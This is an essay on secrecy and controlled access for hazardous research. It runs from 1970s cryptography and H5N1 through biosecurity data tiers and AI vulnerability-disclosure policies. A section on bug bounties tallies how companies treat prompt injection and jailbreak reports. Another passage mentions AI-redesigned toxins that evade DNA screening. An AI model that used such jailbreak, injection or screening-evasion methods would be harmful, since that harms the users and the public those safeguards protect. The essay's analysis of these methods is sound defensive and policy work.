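In the 1970s, researchers outside government began developing powerful new ways of encrypting messages. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, worried that other governments would adopt codes it could not break or find weaknesses in the codes they already used. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, explains that codes and machines stay in use for decades. The NSA was then working on equipment meant to last until 2030.

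The first warning came in 1977, when Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that presenting certain papers at an upcoming cryptography symposium might break the law on arms exports. The papers included work by Martin Hellman and others at Stanford University, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The institute held the symposium anyway. Professors presented some graduate students' papers so that their universities would back them legally, and the government took no action. The NSA's director denied that the agency was behind the letter.

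The government could compel secrecy in some cases. When George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device, the Patent Office ordered him to keep its principles secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason, no end date and no information about appeals. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted both orders in 1978.

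Officials could also control research through its funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, let the NSA review grant proposals on cryptography. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, saying that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security. The NSF funded Adleman on condition that he submit anything potentially classifiable and wait up to 60 days for a decision. Rivest's university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found this wording incompatible with its own policy and negotiated a different version. It also pointed out that it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other researchers for comment.

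The Public Cryptography Study Group then looked for a general solution. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review of every cryptography paper, partly because its members had no security clearance and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. The group proposed that authors send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would explain any changes it wanted, as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a ruling from five people, two chosen by the NSA and three by the President's science adviser, but neither authors nor journals would have to follow the ruling.

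Davida, a member, cast the only vote against the plan. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme and found security problems in two. Wallerstein reports that everyone was satisfied with how both cases ended but does not explain what the authors changed. The low number could mean that the scheme worked smoothly, that cryptographers rarely wrote anything dangerous, or that authors with dangerous papers did not submit them. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get through. It also disliked reviewing papers at the same time as the journals, since other people had copies by then.

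Most of the knowledge that had alarmed the NSA became public. According to a history of the dispute quoted in the Encryption Compendium, open discussion of advanced algorithms marked the end of the government's control over cryptographic information at home. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law review article, argued that the voluntary system had failed. But secrecy is a poor measure of success, because banks and businesses needed strong encryption to protect themselves from fraud and sabotage. Wallerstein acknowledged that too much secrecy could also harm national security.

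### The hydrogen bomb article of 1979

The government had much stronger legal powers over nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts all data on their design unless officials have declassified it, and allows the government to ask a court to stop publication. In February 1979 the editors of *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article about the hydrogen bomb and asked it to check the technical details. The article's author, freelance writer Howard Morland, said his information was already public. He wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons.

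The department asked the magazine to remove the restricted parts and offered to help rewrite them. *The Progressive* refused, and the government sued, arguing that even facts from public sources could become dangerous once somebody selected and combined them.

Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin accepted this argument in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He found that the article contained important concepts that were not publicly available. He thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though it would not let anyone build one in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many skilled people. He reasoned that wrongly ruling for the government would damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war, which nobody could correct afterwards.

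The judge was reluctant to be the first to issue such an order. He offered the parties a panel of two weapons scientists, two journalists and a lawyer to try to agree on the deletions. The parties did not accept, and on 26 March he issued the injunction. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* describes it as one of the few American rulings to block a story before publication.

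The injunction kept *The Progressive* from publishing Morland's article for nearly six months, but it did not stop others from working on the same problem. According to the magazine's own account, *Wrestling with Leviathan*, nuclear "hobbyists" set out to prove that the information was not really secret. One of them, the computer programmer Charles Hansen, put what he had worked out in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. On 16 September the *Madison Press Connection*, which had a circulation of 11,398 according to Time's *Printing atomic "secrets"*, printed the letter with a diagram. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article.

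The lawsuit also created new hazards. To prove that the article was dangerous, officials had to explain to the court which parts were right and why they mattered. When they abandoned the case, they asked the judge to protect the sealed documents because some were "more sensitive than the Morland article", according to the press report *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*. The government was also investigating whether anyone had leaked them.

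If officials had said nothing about whether Morland was right, his article would have been one amateur's theory in a small magazine. By suing, the government told every reader that he was at least partly correct. It is hard to establish whether this helped any country build a bomb, since weapons programmes do not disclose their sources and the industrial obstacles that Judge Warren described remained.

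### The influenza papers of 2011 to 2013

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that has killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily between humans. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam announced that his team had made a version that passed through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had done similar experiments. The US government had funded both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

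The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity examined the manuscripts and in December voted unanimously that neither journal should publish the full methods. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* reports that authorised researchers would still have had access to them. The board could only give advice and, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, had no legal power to change the articles or stop their publication.

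Other American bodies had more formal power. The National Institutes of Health required Fouchier's department to follow its policies as a condition of funding, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. But under a 1985 presidential directive, the government could only classify basic research or let scientists publish it freely. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that classification was impractical because the teams had worked in unclassified laboratories. Officials could require redaction only through export controls. The board had therefore recommended a compromise that American policy did not provide for.

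In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to this type of experiment, which eventually lasted a year. The argument over the existing papers continued. In February, a meeting at the World Health Organization recommended full publication because the results would help countries watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The advisory board cleared both revised manuscripts in March. A third of its members still opposed publishing Fouchier's, according to *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017).

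The Dutch government then announced that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his manuscript to *Science*, an American journal. European Union rules restrict the export of technology with both civil and military uses, including information on certain viruses. Enemark found no earlier case in Europe where a government had applied the rules to a scientific paper. The rules exempt "basic scientific research", and Fouchier thought his work qualified.

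Fouchier first said he would submit the paper without a licence, as CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012) reported on 17 April. He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Within days he applied under protest, and the government granted the licence at the end of the month. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. In its *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015), the European Society for Virology blamed the licence for the gap between the two publications and noted that nobody knew whether Fouchier would have needed one to publish in a European journal.

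His employer, a medical centre, went to court to overturn the requirement. In September 2013 a Dutch court sided with the government, which meant that similar studies would need licences too, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. An appeal court annulled the ruling in the summer of 2015, reasoning that the medical centre had no grounds for complaint because the government had granted the licence. The court therefore never decided whether the exemption for basic research applied. *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015) found that the legal basis for licensing such papers was still unclear in August 2015, and that Dutch ministries had failed to agree on a common policy.

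Fouchier applied for an export licence under threat of prison, but the threat did not keep any of his methods secret. Advice, funding conditions and export law together delayed the papers by several months. During that time, the dispute brought the experiments far more publicity than a technical paper on ferrets normally gets.

### How often life-science journals object

Journal editors had the final say over many of the most disputed papers in biology, and they nearly always published them. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists controversies over the 1918 influenza virus, the H5N1 and H7N1 strains, and horsepox, and in each case editors and their advisers decided to publish. *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* says that journals "hardly ever" reject papers on biosafety or biosecurity grounds. More often, editors ask for more detail on safety precautions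 and print an editorial on the scientific value of the work.

Most journals had no procedure for such papers. David Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences wrote to 400 randomly chosen life-science journals, and 155 replied. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that 7.7% of these (about twelve) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and 5.8% (about nine) had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use papers without having heard the term, so the survey may have missed papers that nobody recognised as dual-use.

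These figures could mean that dangerous papers are rare, as the NSA's two in 46 would suggest for cryptography, or that editors overlook them. Checks at the funding stage are also hard to judge. Several British funders began checking grant applications for possible misuse in 2005, but *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that little was made public about how such assessments worked, so outsiders could not tell how many projects they had changed.

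### Where restraint held, and what AI research lacks

The table compares the cases with AI research on four conditions that helped physicists keep their secret in 1940.

| Case | People who had to cooperate | Agreement on the danger | Control over publication | Credit for withheld work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | A few laboratories in several countries | Partial | Journals, mostly willing to help | Date of receipt on record |
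| Fission, 1940 | Fission researchers in one country | Strong, because of the war | Journals, all following one committee | Date on record, publication promised |
| Cryptography | A few dozen researchers | Weak | Journals, free to ignore the NSA | Little needed, as nearly everything appeared |
| *The Progressive* | Anyone able to work out the secret | Weak | A court, over named publications | None |
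| H5N1 | Two research teams | Weak | Two journals and the Dutch government | Redacted papers in leading journals |
| AI | Many thousands of researchers | Weak | Nobody, since authors can post papers themselves | Usually none |

Having few authors was not enough to prevent publication, since the H5N1 dispute involved only two teams and both published. A promise of credit was not enough either, because Szilard offered one in 1939 and still failed, despite the support of several laboratories and an important editor. The biggest change by the time Breit's scheme took hold was the war. German troops were overrunning France, and scientists who had opposed secrecy six months earlier now accepted it. Breit also needed only American journals and wrote to their editors as a member of an official body, whereas Szilard had approached the French as a private individual. One success in such unusual circumstances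 can't show how much each of these differences mattered.

The physicists of 1940 could keep working together because they trusted one another and wanted to hide their results from Germany. AI researchers have no comparable shared enemy. They work for competing companies in rival countries, and many think faster progress is good. Alignment researchers who found a cheaper training method would have to hide it from most of their own field.

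AI research is also too large a field for a committee that passes manuscripts around by post. Cryptographers published fewer than 100 papers a year when the NSA began its reviews, while NeurIPS alone receives thousands of submissions. The field's size does help secrecy in one way, because nobody notices a single missing paper. If a whole laboratory stopped publishing on a subject, its competitors would probably notice, as Flerov did.

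Credit is the easiest of the missing conditions to supply. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a 2023 review for AI companies by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, recommends storing sensitive findings in private repositories that record the date. An AI researcher could then show when they made a discovery, as Turner could from the date *Physical Review* received his paper. A student looking for a first job would need more, because employers would not be allowed to see the work. Szilard's idea of extra pay for young physicists addressed the same problem.

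Like Judge Warren, Wasil and colleagues give weight to the fact that publication is irreversible. But waiting can do permanent harm too. If a country misses a dangerous change in a wild flu virus because nobody published what to look for, publishing later will not undo the outbreak.

Nuclear secrets had a second layer of protection that many AI findings lack. Someone who knows how a bomb works still needs rare materials and a large industry, and governments can watch or restrict both. Those obstacles remained after the hydrogen bomb article came out. A reader of the cheaper training method may need only the computers she already has. One participant in the 2020 discussion among alignment researchers thought the difficulty was reversed in AI, where the hard part is knowing what to do rather than finding the hardware.

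Small models take few specialised chips to train, while the largest take enormous numbers. But the companies that own those chips would benefit most from reading about a new method. They lack only the idea, so withholding it would achieve more than withholding Morland's hydrogen bomb article did, until someone else found it.

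## Sharing hazardous results under agreed conditions

In 2011 the US biosecurity board wanted journals to print the two H5N1 papers without their full methods, and wanted authorised researchers to receive the missing details, but the government had no practical way to arrange that access. In October 2025 *Science* published a paper by Microsoft researchers and colleagues with a system for granting such access. Scientists can apply for the data and code that the paper leaves out, but must sign a binding agreement before they receive them.

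### The arrangement at IBBIS

The paper concerns the software that DNA manufacturers use to check orders for dangerous sequences. Its authors found that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that the software no longer recognised them. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, says the team began the project in late 2023, worked in confidence with manufacturers and other organisations for ten months, and delayed publication until fixes to the software were in wide use.

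Even after the repairs, details of the methods and failures could help an attacker, so the team still had to decide how much to publish. It consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full publication so that other scientists could reproduce the work and build on it, while others urged restraint.

The team gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. The material is divided into several tiers, from low-risk summaries through technical data to the software. An applicant tells IBBIS who she is, where she works and what she wants to do. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether she is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. If it approves her, she signs a usage agreement that includes a promise not to disclose what she receives.

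This arrangement could last for decades, whereas OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 lasted nine months. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. The team gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and administration.

Microsoft's description of the agreement includes no penalty for breaking it. IBBIS could presumably sue someone who leaked a file or refuse them further access, and their employer might discipline them. But IBBIS would first have to find out who leaked the file, and no court could retrieve the copies. The agreement probably deters a scientist with a career to protect much more than it deters someone who lied on the application.

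Because applicants must state an affiliation, a capable scientist without an employer may find it hard to qualify. The description also mentions no appeal. This matters because IBBIS has a stake in the paper, as Horvitz introduced its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, as a co-author in a Microsoft podcast. IBBIS controls the data that another scientist would need to find mistakes in its own employee's work, and it received its endowment from the paper's team. An endowment gives donors less influence than a grant they can cancel every year. Even so, a critic whom IBBIS turned away would have reason to be suspicious unless people unconnected to the paper had made the decision.

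Horvitz believed that *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access as a way of managing an information hazard. Scientists must also go through IBBIS to request the supplementary data for a second paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, which Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues published in July 2026. Horvitz and Alexanian co-wrote both papers, so the second shows that the arrangement can be reused, but not that other research groups want it.

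*Science* published the finding that AI tools could redesign toxins to evade screening, while IBBIS holds the material a person would need to do it quickly. The alignment researcher with the cheaper training method could deposit her code and test model in the same way, but that would not protect the method, which can be stated in one sentence.

### Graded controls on biological data

Scientists have also proposed access conditions for AI training data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that governments should restrict access to a small part of new virus data, because models trained on it could help someone design a more dangerous virus.

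Each developer currently decides alone what data to leave out. The team behind Evo 2, an open model that can design genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, complained that developers had "no expert-backed guidance" and had to make their best guess (Euronews, 2026). Other people can also undo a developer's choice. When some of the researchers behind the proposal trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting such sequences. Excluding the data therefore achieves less while anyone can download both the model and the missing sequences.

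Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | Data that could teach a model about | Condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything else, including most biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a log of who used what |
| 2 | How viruses with pandemic potential in animals spread to new hosts or escape detection | Proof of identity |
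| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Approval of the particular use |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural ones | Screening of the applicant beforehand |

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment. In such an environment, researchers send their programs to secure computers that hold the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. The researchers never get a copy of the data. Health researchers already use systems like this, such as OpenSAFELY in England, to study patient records. For AI, the operators would also need much more computing power and would have to stop users from taking away the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data.

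In the American version of the plan, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The scientist in charge of a project would classify its data before collecting any, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues included the deadline and the appeal because committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are almost impossible to challenge.

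The plan is only partly voluntary. Scientists can choose whether to apply for restricted data, but those who produce such data would have to follow the rules even without government funding. Bloomfield and colleagues do not specify the penalties. Their plan would shut out people who cannot prove their identity or get their project approved, and small laboratories might struggle to pay for secure computing unless Congress subsidised it.

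### How much data to restrict

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues say the researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls at a conference, and that the framework's five levels were a later attempt to work out the details. The endorsements therefore show support for the principle but not for the details, which are what critics dispute.

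The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warned that restricting large amounts of training data would be impractical and more likely to hinder research, because a model's abilities depend on its data. The new proposal is meant to avoid this by leaving most data open. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), the *Science* version, also recommends that governments regularly reassess the restrictions.

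But restricting only data about human pathogens may not work. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, called it an open question whether such controls would be enough or would have to cover more of biology. Bloomfield and colleagues share this doubt. They based their levels on the assumption that a dangerous model needs measurements of what viruses do, such as how well they evade immunity. Yet several models already predict, from a virus's genetic sequence alone, how well it will survive and multiply. A great many sequences are already public, so if larger models can learn enough from them, restricting the measurements would achieve much less.

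Access controls could also cause delays in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, so the answer depends on when the exemption begins. Scientists published the first genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and vaccine designers started work within days. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency nearly three weeks after the genome was published, so an exemption that began with the declaration would have come too late for the designers.

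The genome alone would have been at level 1, where registration might take only minutes. Measurements of how the virus attaches to human cells would have been at level 3 or 4, where a project needs approval. The exemption also covers only the pathogen causing the outbreak, although scientists facing a new virus learn a lot from its relatives. Officials could solve part of the problem by starting the exemption at the first confirmed cluster of cases and including related viruses. But they would then open some hazardous data because of outbreaks that turned out to be small.

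The proposal also competes with government plans to use more data. Axios cited the Genesis Mission, a White House programme from late 2025 to train AI systems on huge scientific datasets. The two could coexist if the government kept the riskiest data in secure environments, but officials under pressure to move fast may not want a new board that must approve their experiments.

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would apply conditions to the finished tools. It sorts tools by risk and gives providers criteria for deciding whether a user is legitimate and ways to check the user's identity. NTI adds that managed access lets a provider oversee how people use a tool. If the tool runs on the provider's own computers, the provider can also cut off a user who breaks the terms, which is much quicker than suing somebody who already has a copy. For academic laboratories,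 the main obstacle may be that somebody has to run the service for years, and a hiring committee that gives credit for a popular open-source program may give none for one that few people can use.

### Telling the developer first

In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it to the company privately and publishes after the company has had time to fix it. This is called coordinated disclosure. Researchers who use it accept the company's rules on what they may test and when they may publish. In return they may receive payment, public credit or a "safe harbour", a promise that the company will not take legal action against them.

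Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 40% paid for reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% gave only a contact address. The remaining 36% had no public way to report a flaw. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and these often accepted some kinds and refused others:

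| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model or its secrets | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (instructions planted in what a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

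Companies mostly accepted reports of flaws that threaten their own systems, customers or secrets. They more often excluded jailbreaks, although a criminal could use one to get dangerous help from a model. Google's policy says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all of them may be impossible. OpenAI's says that problems with a model's safety are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. The company takes reports of these problems through another channel, without payment. Anthropic expanded its reward programme to look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden request.

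These policies may understate what companies do. Piao and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had fixed AI flaws even though its policy did not mention such flaws. The researchers could not observe internal testing or see the rules of private programmes.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose her payment and, if the policy offers one, her safe harbour. Of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, 67% had a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. Without a safe harbour, even a researcher who follows every rule has no promise that the company won't sue. Some policies exclude people from certain countries, often because of export controls. Ten companies ran invitation-only programmes.

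Coordinated disclosure works well when the company can repair the flaw. If it cannot, the researcher must either keep quiet indefinitely or publish an attack that still works. Among the policies that mentioned AI flaws, 65% gave a timetable for responding to reports, but a response does not guarantee a repair. The researcher may also not know whom to tell, since many products use another company's model and the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies using another developer's model either forward reports to that developer or tell researchers which model they use.

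### Sharing among rival companies

Large developers can warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their most advanced models. If one company's staff find a jailbreak that also works on a rival's model, they can report it to that rival without publishing it.

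Only members receive this information, and only companies that develop advanced models can join. This excludes university researchers, smaller developers and companies that have not joined, even if their products have the same flaw. If a member leaked a warning, the others would probably tell it less, whatever the contract allowed them to do. This is close to the soft enforcement Kosoy had in mind in 2020, except that here a signed agreement supports the trust.

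The forum's members have a clear reason to share jailbreaks, since a scandal at one company can bring regulation for all of them. That reason doesn't apply to a cheaper training method, which competitors could use in their next models even if a member shared it only to warn them that AI might advance faster. The forum would be more useful for telling rivals that a model has gained a dangerous ability without explaining how the company trained it.

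### Advisers bound to secrecy

An author who just wants to know whether her result is dangerous may only need a knowledgeable person to ask. In the 2020 discussion, a commenter suggested a web page listing people willing to read drafts in confidence. Some members of the biosecurity community around effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, later suggested a hotline. A newcomer could message a trusted person to ask whether an idea was hazardous and where, if anywhere, to discuss it.

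The author shows the adviser a draft or describes the idea, and the adviser promises to keep it secret. The author promises nothing in return and can ignore the advice without penalty. An adviser who leaked or stole an idea would lose other people's trust, and could also be sued if the two had signed an agreement. Such an agreement would be worth having for the cheaper training method, because the adviser could use the method herself.

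Experienced biosecurity specialists disagree about what counts as hazardous, so the advice an author gets may depend on which adviser takes her call. Having two advisers answer separately would show her whether the question was close. A short manual could answer the common questions, leaving the rest to the advisers.

### When someone else finds the result

The Microsoft team built its method from open-source tools, so another laboratory bound by no agreement could develop a similar method and publish it in full. IBBIS's users might then be the only scientists who could not discuss it. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, but publication by another laboratory would raise the risk while making secrecy pointless. The agreements should therefore also release users from their promise of secrecy once another source has made the same information public.

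A scientist who already works on a similar problem has a reason not to apply. If she reads the files and later publishes a related result, people may suspect she used them, and she may be unable to prove otherwise. If she stays away, she remains free to publish, but IBBIS loses an expert who could have checked or improved the work. She could deposit a sealed and dated description of her own ideas with IBBIS before opening the files, to show what she already knew.

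Biological measurements are harder to duplicate than ideas. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that computing power and programming skill are now widely available, whereas producing biological data still takes money and expertise. A person refused access to level 4 data would need a suitable laboratory to replace it, but could come up with the training method just by thinking.

A criminal may discover a flaw in an AI system while the company is still fixing it. The longer the repair takes, the more likely this becomes, and users who don't know about the flaw cannot protect themselves. A fixed publication date pressures the company to hurry. If a repair is impossible, the researcher could warn users that the flaw exists and withhold the working attack.

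### Overload and closed circles

An adviser who reads drafts one day a week and spends two hours on each can read four a week, or about 200 a year. If a conference receives 20,000 papers and authors want advice on 1% of them, she could read all 200 drafts if they came at a steady rate. But authors tend to finish papers just before the deadline. If all 200 drafts arrived within four weeks, the conference would need 13 such advisers.

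Members of the biosecurity community complained that much of the work of bringing in new people depended on the approval of one large funder, whose staff had little time. Newcomers could not find out why the staff considered some subjects too dangerous to discuss, so they deferred to the staff and kept to the few projects they knew were acceptable. If advisers explained their reasons, at least for harmless examples, it would help newcomers learn to judge for themselves, and advisers would eventually have fewer questions to answer.

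A deadline protects applicants only if missing it has a consequence for the review process. A scientist's own classification of new data could stand until the committee responds, since most data are harmless. Late decisions on access to level 4 data should go to the appeal body, because granting access automatically would be reckless.

Tiers can also help people the reviewers do not know. A student could start with low-risk material, follow the rules for a year, and then cite that record when applying for riskier material. IBBIS's arrangement already has tiers and could work like this. It would be harder for the Frontier Model Forum, because its members share warnings about their own products and would be reluctant to give those warnings to outsiders who have nothing to offer in return.

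### Checking what readers cannot see

Horvitz says that the IBBIS arrangement lets approved scientists replicate and extend the work. This is better than the secrecy at Conjecture or MIRI, where few outsiders could point out mistakes. But the people who hold the data also choose who may check it, and a scientist who finds an error may be unable to prove it in public without breaking her agreement. The agreement could let her publish her conclusion and send the supporting details to the journal's editors, who would have to accept the same terms. IBBIS could also pay a team independent of the authors to repeat the main analysis and announce whether it succeeded.

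Some security measures would make it harder to check results. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest planting decoys among the restricted data, such as a protein that could not fold, so that the operators notice when a thief uses one. They warn that an honest scientist might use a decoy by accident. She could then fail to replicate a sound result, or reach a false one by relying on the invented data. Where possible, trusted research environments would also give her summaries instead of the raw sequences, and she could not see mistakes made in preparing them.

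The same environments can make other parts of the work easier to check. Some health systems keep a public log of every program that researchers run on the real data. A reader could learn from the log that a team tried 40 analyses and reported three, which a paper with open data might not reveal. Companies that receive reports of AI flaws could similarly publish how many reports they received, how many flaws they repaired and how long the repairs took. Outsiders still could not test the flaws, but the researchers who reported them could say whether the figures matched their own experience.

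## How authors respond to restrictions, and when a rule does more good than harm

An author who has to withhold a paper, or a scientist who cannot get restricted data, may obey or may respond in a way that leaves the finding as public as before and better known. The value of a restriction depends on how many authors respond in each way, including those whose work was never dangerous.

| Response | Example | More likely when |
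|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Connor Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 private | The author respects the people asking and has talked to them |
| Formal compliance | NeurIPS authors wrote impact statements and published their findings in full | Reviewers check what authors write rather than what they do |
| Publication elsewhere | People discussed Roko's deleted argument on other websites | Another outlet costs little to use |
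| Open challenge | *The Progressive* fought the government in court | An organisation pays for the lawyers |
| Resignation | Economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI | The author can afford to go |
| Leaking | Daniel Ellsberg released the Pentagon Papers | Objections inside the organisation seem useless |
| Silence beyond what the rule requires | MIRI feared that researchers would avoid new ideas if they had to ask whether each was safe to share | The limits are vague and the penalties heavy |

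The same dispute can produce several of these responses. Ron Fouchier first said he would publish his flu paper without an export licence, then applied for one under protest, and his employer later challenged the requirement in court.

### Leaving, objecting and staying

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people disappointed by a company, organisation or state can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more willing to complain first.

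Hirschman's theory would predict a good deal of exit from forums, because an author who dislikes a moderator's decision can post on another site within minutes. A company researcher has to give up her salary to leave, and her contract may still forbid her to publish what she found there. She has good reason to try voice if her managers will listen to objections, but otherwise she may keep quiet and resent the restriction, or leak her findings. The cases in the table are too few to test these predictions.

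Hirschman also warned that easy exit can weaken voice. His example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed inefficient despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to demand improvements had switched to lorries, and the railway could survive without them. Similarly, if every author who thinks a rule is too strict posts elsewhere, moderators will hear mainly from people who agree with it, and may take the lack of complaints as a sign that the rule works.

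The authors who leave may also be less careful than those who stay. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023) warn in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* that barring qualified scientists from a sensitive subject could leave it to extremists. In AI, a cautious author might publish a hazardous method without its most dangerous step. If she obeys a ban on publishing it, readers may get the method from someone who includes that step.

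### Decisions that authors regard as fair

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about ordinary laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities had a right to their obedience reported breaking fewer laws, even after Tyler allowed for how likely they thought they were to be caught. Their opinion of the authorities depended more on whether police and courts had treated them fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted. They cared about whether they could state their case and whether officials seemed neutral, honest and polite.

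OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 fits this pattern. Leahy got a hearing and withheld his model, while the Brown University students got no reply and released theirs. But the students had never asked whether they should publish, and their copy was much better than his, so the comparison is weak evidence. Tyler's subjects were also reporting on minor offences, where obeying usually takes a few minutes or a few dollars. A researcher who withholds a major discovery may lose the achievement that would have made her career, and a polite hearing may not make up for that.

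*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a procedure with some of the features Tyler's subjects valued. A committee would consider each request to withhold an alignment result. Its members would include at least the project's leader, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. If the knowledge was proprietary, a company could use its own safety team in place of the outside expert, but claims in the higher tiers would still need a named external reviewer. For claims at the third tier, a standing body would have to take minutes. The committee is one part of the procedure, which has five required elements, and the absence of any element would be a reason to refuse the restriction.

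An author who led the project would therefore sit on the committee, and the people who wanted secrecy would have to complete the paperwork. At Conjecture, by contrast, a project stayed secret as long as one member refused to release it. The proposal aims for a "documented and contestable decision", although the restricted content would remain secret. Outsiders could check who took part and whether they followed the procedure, but would have to trust the external reviewer about whether the danger was real.

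Clark and colleagues also suggest that journals survey the people who submit papers about whether they were treated fairly, and publish the results. They know of journals that already run such surveys, but none that publish the results. They would also like journals to publish reviews of rejected papers if the authors agree. Publishing satisfaction scores is safe, but publishing the reviews of a hazardous paper would be unwise, because the reviewers' objections might reveal exactly which part is dangerous.

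None of this affects an author who doesn't realise her work might be hazardous. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, many studies have found that relatively few life scientists are aware of how others might misuse their research, so procedures that depend on scientists to flag their own projects cannot work as intended. Scientists who do notice a danger also have an interest in playing it down. A research centre in Maryland therefore proposed independent review by people with both scientific and security expertise.

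### What AI researchers say they want

Zhang and colleagues surveyed AI researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 responded, about 17% of those invited. They found that 59% supported pre-publication review of work that might do harm. Respondents mostly wanted to require authors to share descriptions of their methods and results, but leaned towards only encouraging them to share other parts of a project, such as code.

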